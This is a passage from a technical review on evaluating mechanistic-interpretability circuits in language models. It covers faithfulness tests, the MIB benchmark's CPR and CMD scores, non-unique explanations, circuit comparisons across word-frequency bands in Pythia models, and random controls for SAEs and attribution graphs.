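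A circuit can fail these tests without being arbitrary. In a looser test, the IOI and date circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90 percent of the model's edges. This is weaker evidence than the 90 percent figure suggests, because a random circuit of that size can still miss a vital edge. Passing the strict tests is also hard to interpret. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when no problem is detected, which is more likely with few or noisy prompts, and the researchers did not measure how often the tests miss real problems.

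In a test of necessity with resample ablation, removing the IOI or date circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removing a circuit is not enough evidence of its quality.

### Comparing methods on a shared benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare methods for finding circuits under the same conditions. It has four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. It uses four language models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and another small model whose circuit is known.

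Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges upwards, and MIB averages over the sizes. With $C_k$ as the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk .$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, while the circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0 for circuits that match the model. If a circuit omits only a head that lowers the right answer's logit, its faithfulness exceeds 1, which improves the CPR but worsens the CMD. Neither score changes if a circuit omits two heads whose effects cancel.

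Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) did best on average. On IOI, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Exact patching of single edges had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, perhaps partly because its long running time limited the number of examples.

A CMD near zero is weak evidence of how well a method does on circuits small enough for a person to read. The integral weights each range of sizes by its width, so half the weight goes to circuits with more than half of the model's edges. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing up to 1 percent of edges and match the model perfectly from 2 percent on. With MIB's method of integration, the method's CMD would be about 0.014, as good as the best published results. In GPT-2 small, 1 percent is already about 325 edges.

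Bayat Makou and colleagues preferred the slower search by Conmy and colleagues for their study of a copying task. In their larger models, it found circuits with roughly 3 to 9 percent of the edges that retained 79 to 99 percent of the model's accuracy. EAP-IG circuits of the same size retained only 2 to 15 percent of the accuracy, possibly because choosing edges one at a time can leave gaps in the paths. The tasks and measures differ from MIB's, but the results show that a high rank on that benchmark doesn't guarantee a good small circuit.

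*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods. One team combined several methods and raised the CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effects changed sign between samples of the data. Its method matched or slightly improved on the best CMD in several settings, but did worse on the colour questions in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits prefer the right name more than twice as strongly as the model does, so the increase should not be read as a better account of the model.

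MIB's second track tests intermediate steps, which these scores don't measure. A researcher proposes an algorithm and the features that hold one of its variables. In an addition example, the model gets "17+25=", but the features for the carried digit take their values from "30+47=", which has no carry. If the algorithm and features are right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Over many such pairs, with the best features found in any layer, Gemma-2-2B gave the predicted answer 44 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 65 percent, so the carrying algorithm was at best a partial account of how they add. On the easier science questions, with features for the position of the right answer, the rates were 88 percent for Gemma and 84 percent for Llama.

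This test can detect an explanation that gets the right outputs through the wrong steps, such as a lookup table with no carried digit. Features can still pass if they control a variable but aren't what the model normally uses, especially when researchers train them to pass.

### Several explanations that all pass

More than one circuit may pass every available test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained small MLPs on Boolean functions and found many circuits with zero error, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that aligned with the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

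Explanations that pass the same tests can conflict. For example, "exactly one of $a$ and $b$" can be computed as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". Both always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. If a network contains values that match both sets of steps, testing its outputs can't distinguish the two explanations, and both may pass a test of one intermediate value. Nobody can list all the explanations of a language model, so researchers usually report the first one that passes.

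The data used to find a circuit add another source of variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats the importance of each edge $e$ as an unknown quantity that researchers estimate from a sample of prompts and perturbations. The final circuit is

$$C = \mathcal{A}\big(\{\hat{S}(e)\}, \Lambda\big),$$

where $\hat{S}(e)$ is the estimated importance, $\mathcal{A}$ is the rule for selecting edges and $\Lambda$ is its settings, such as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.10 and an edge's estimate varies between 0.09 and 0.11 from sample to sample, the edge will appear in some circuits and not in others, although the model hasn't changed. Researchers seldom report this uncertainty. Repeating the search on new samples would expose it, but would not expose a bias that affects every sample in the same way.

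Changing the type of prompt is a harder test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes IOI circuits found on one version of the task and tests them on others. A circuit found on prompts with two people scored $-0.62$ on prompts with three. But this circuit had only 5 percent of the edges and scored just 0.07 on the two-person prompts, so it had hardly any success to transfer.

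### Different circuits, similar behaviour

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits with different edges also work differently. In their task, a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words, and then "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". They kept the task the same but varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. With five Pythia models and three independent samples per condition, this gave 75 circuits.

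They measured overlap as the share of edges that two circuits have in common. They also tested circuits found on the two rarer bands with words from the two more common bands, and vice versa.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Rare-word circuits on common words | Common-word circuits on rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 43% | 29% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 86% |
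| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 97% | 92% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 83% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 92% | 72% |

The percentages are accuracies. In the largest model, two searches on the same kind of words shared only 39 percent of their edges, so most of the difference between bands would appear even if the band stayed the same. The remaining gap is small but statistically reliable.

To test whether the differences between the circuits reflected different mechanisms, the researchers started with the edges found in all five word bands and added those found in only one. The added edges helped on other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own, whereas specialized edges should help mainly on their own band. In every model above 70M parameters, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99 percent of the circuits' accuracy. Swapping internal representations between bands also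 gave no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms.

The drop to 72 percent in the largest model is the main evidence for specialization. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain 3.2 percent of the model's edges for the rarest band, compared with 2.5 percent for the most common band. Results from a second task, subject–verb agreement, support this explanation, because rare-word circuits were not consistently larger there and circuits from common words transferred better in four of the five models.

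The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. This makes the negative result more credible, although copying and answering from memory differ much more than two slightly different ways of copying do.

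Testing each circuit on the other's prompts therefore shows when an apparent difference between mechanisms isn't real. But a large circuit could pass this test by containing a separate mechanism for each kind of prompt, so the experiment with added edges is also important.

Many studies test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In this study, that raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A circuit can therefore pass such a test with the right components but the wrong connections. However, when Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit, edge-level scores were higher, so finer evaluation doesn't always lower the score. The extra connections may restore parts of the model that either help or hurt performance.

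### Random and simple controls

Each of these 75 circuits beat 100 random sets of the same number of edges. They are therefore better than chance, but the random sets did not have to form connected paths, and many probably couldn't carry a signal from the prompt to the output. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from complete paths, which is a fairer comparison. Even then, a circuit with many wrong edges can beat random ones if it includes a few vital edges.

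Dictionaries need their own controls. One control is an SAE with nearly random directions, like those in the survey by Dai Shi and colleagues. If this SAE scores about as well as a trained one, the trained SAE's high score is little evidence that training found the right directions.

Another control is to train the SAE normally on a transformer with random weights. This transformer has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words in the text, so its SAE could have features that respond to particular words and are easy to describe. If these features score as well as those from a trained model, the score mostly measures patterns in the text. Attribution graphs need this control too, since their edges and biases would add up just as exactly for a random transformer. The control detects evidence that doesn't depend on learned computation, but it doesn't show whether an explanation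 of a trained model is correct.

In MIB's second track, Mueller and colleagues compared SAE features with a simpler alternative, the ordinary coordinates of the residual stream, using the same procedure to select each. When the variable was the answer to an easy science question, the coordinates gave the predicted result in Gemma-2-2B 82 percent of the time on average, and the SAE features 70 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 85 and 74 percent. The SAE features may still be easier to understand, but they isolated this variable less well in both models. The experiment did not include transcoders.

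### Applying the tests to attribution graphs

Researchers developed most of these tests for circuits of heads and MLPs that perform a task over many prompts. An attribution graph describes features on one prompt, so only some of the tests apply to it directly.

A researcher can calculate a graph's behavioural faithfulness by ablating the features it leaves out, but must also choose whether to keep or ablate the error nodes. Suppose the full logit difference is 3.0, with 1.8 coming from the chosen features and 1.2 from the error nodes, and the baseline is 0. Keeping the error nodes gives a score of 1, and ablating them gives 0.6. The lower score is the fairer measure of the features as an explanation. Zero is a more natural replacement value for a feature than for a head, because most features are off on most tokens. Mean ablation would slightly activate huge numbers of features that are normally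 off.

Tests of minimality, comparisons with random sets of features, and tests of completeness under joint ablation also work on a single prompt. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to an attribution graph's completeness score, which involves no ablation. Joint ablation is the more useful check for backups because it can activate features that were inactive on the original prompt.

Equivalence and independence tests, MIB's circuit scores and the transfer experiments all need a range of prompts, so a researcher must turn the graph into a general claim before using them. For example, the graph for "Austin" could become the claim that features for a state carry the answer whenever a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing some city. If the claim holds, the same features should pass interchange tests on new cities, and the researcher can count how often they fail.

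Stability is harder to test because the features may change when researchers train a new dictionary. Two graphs could then have no nodes in common, so counting shared edges would be meaningless. Researchers could still compare the effects the graphs predict for the same intervention. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test features, and they list as an open question whether feature-level circuits are as non-unique as component circuits.
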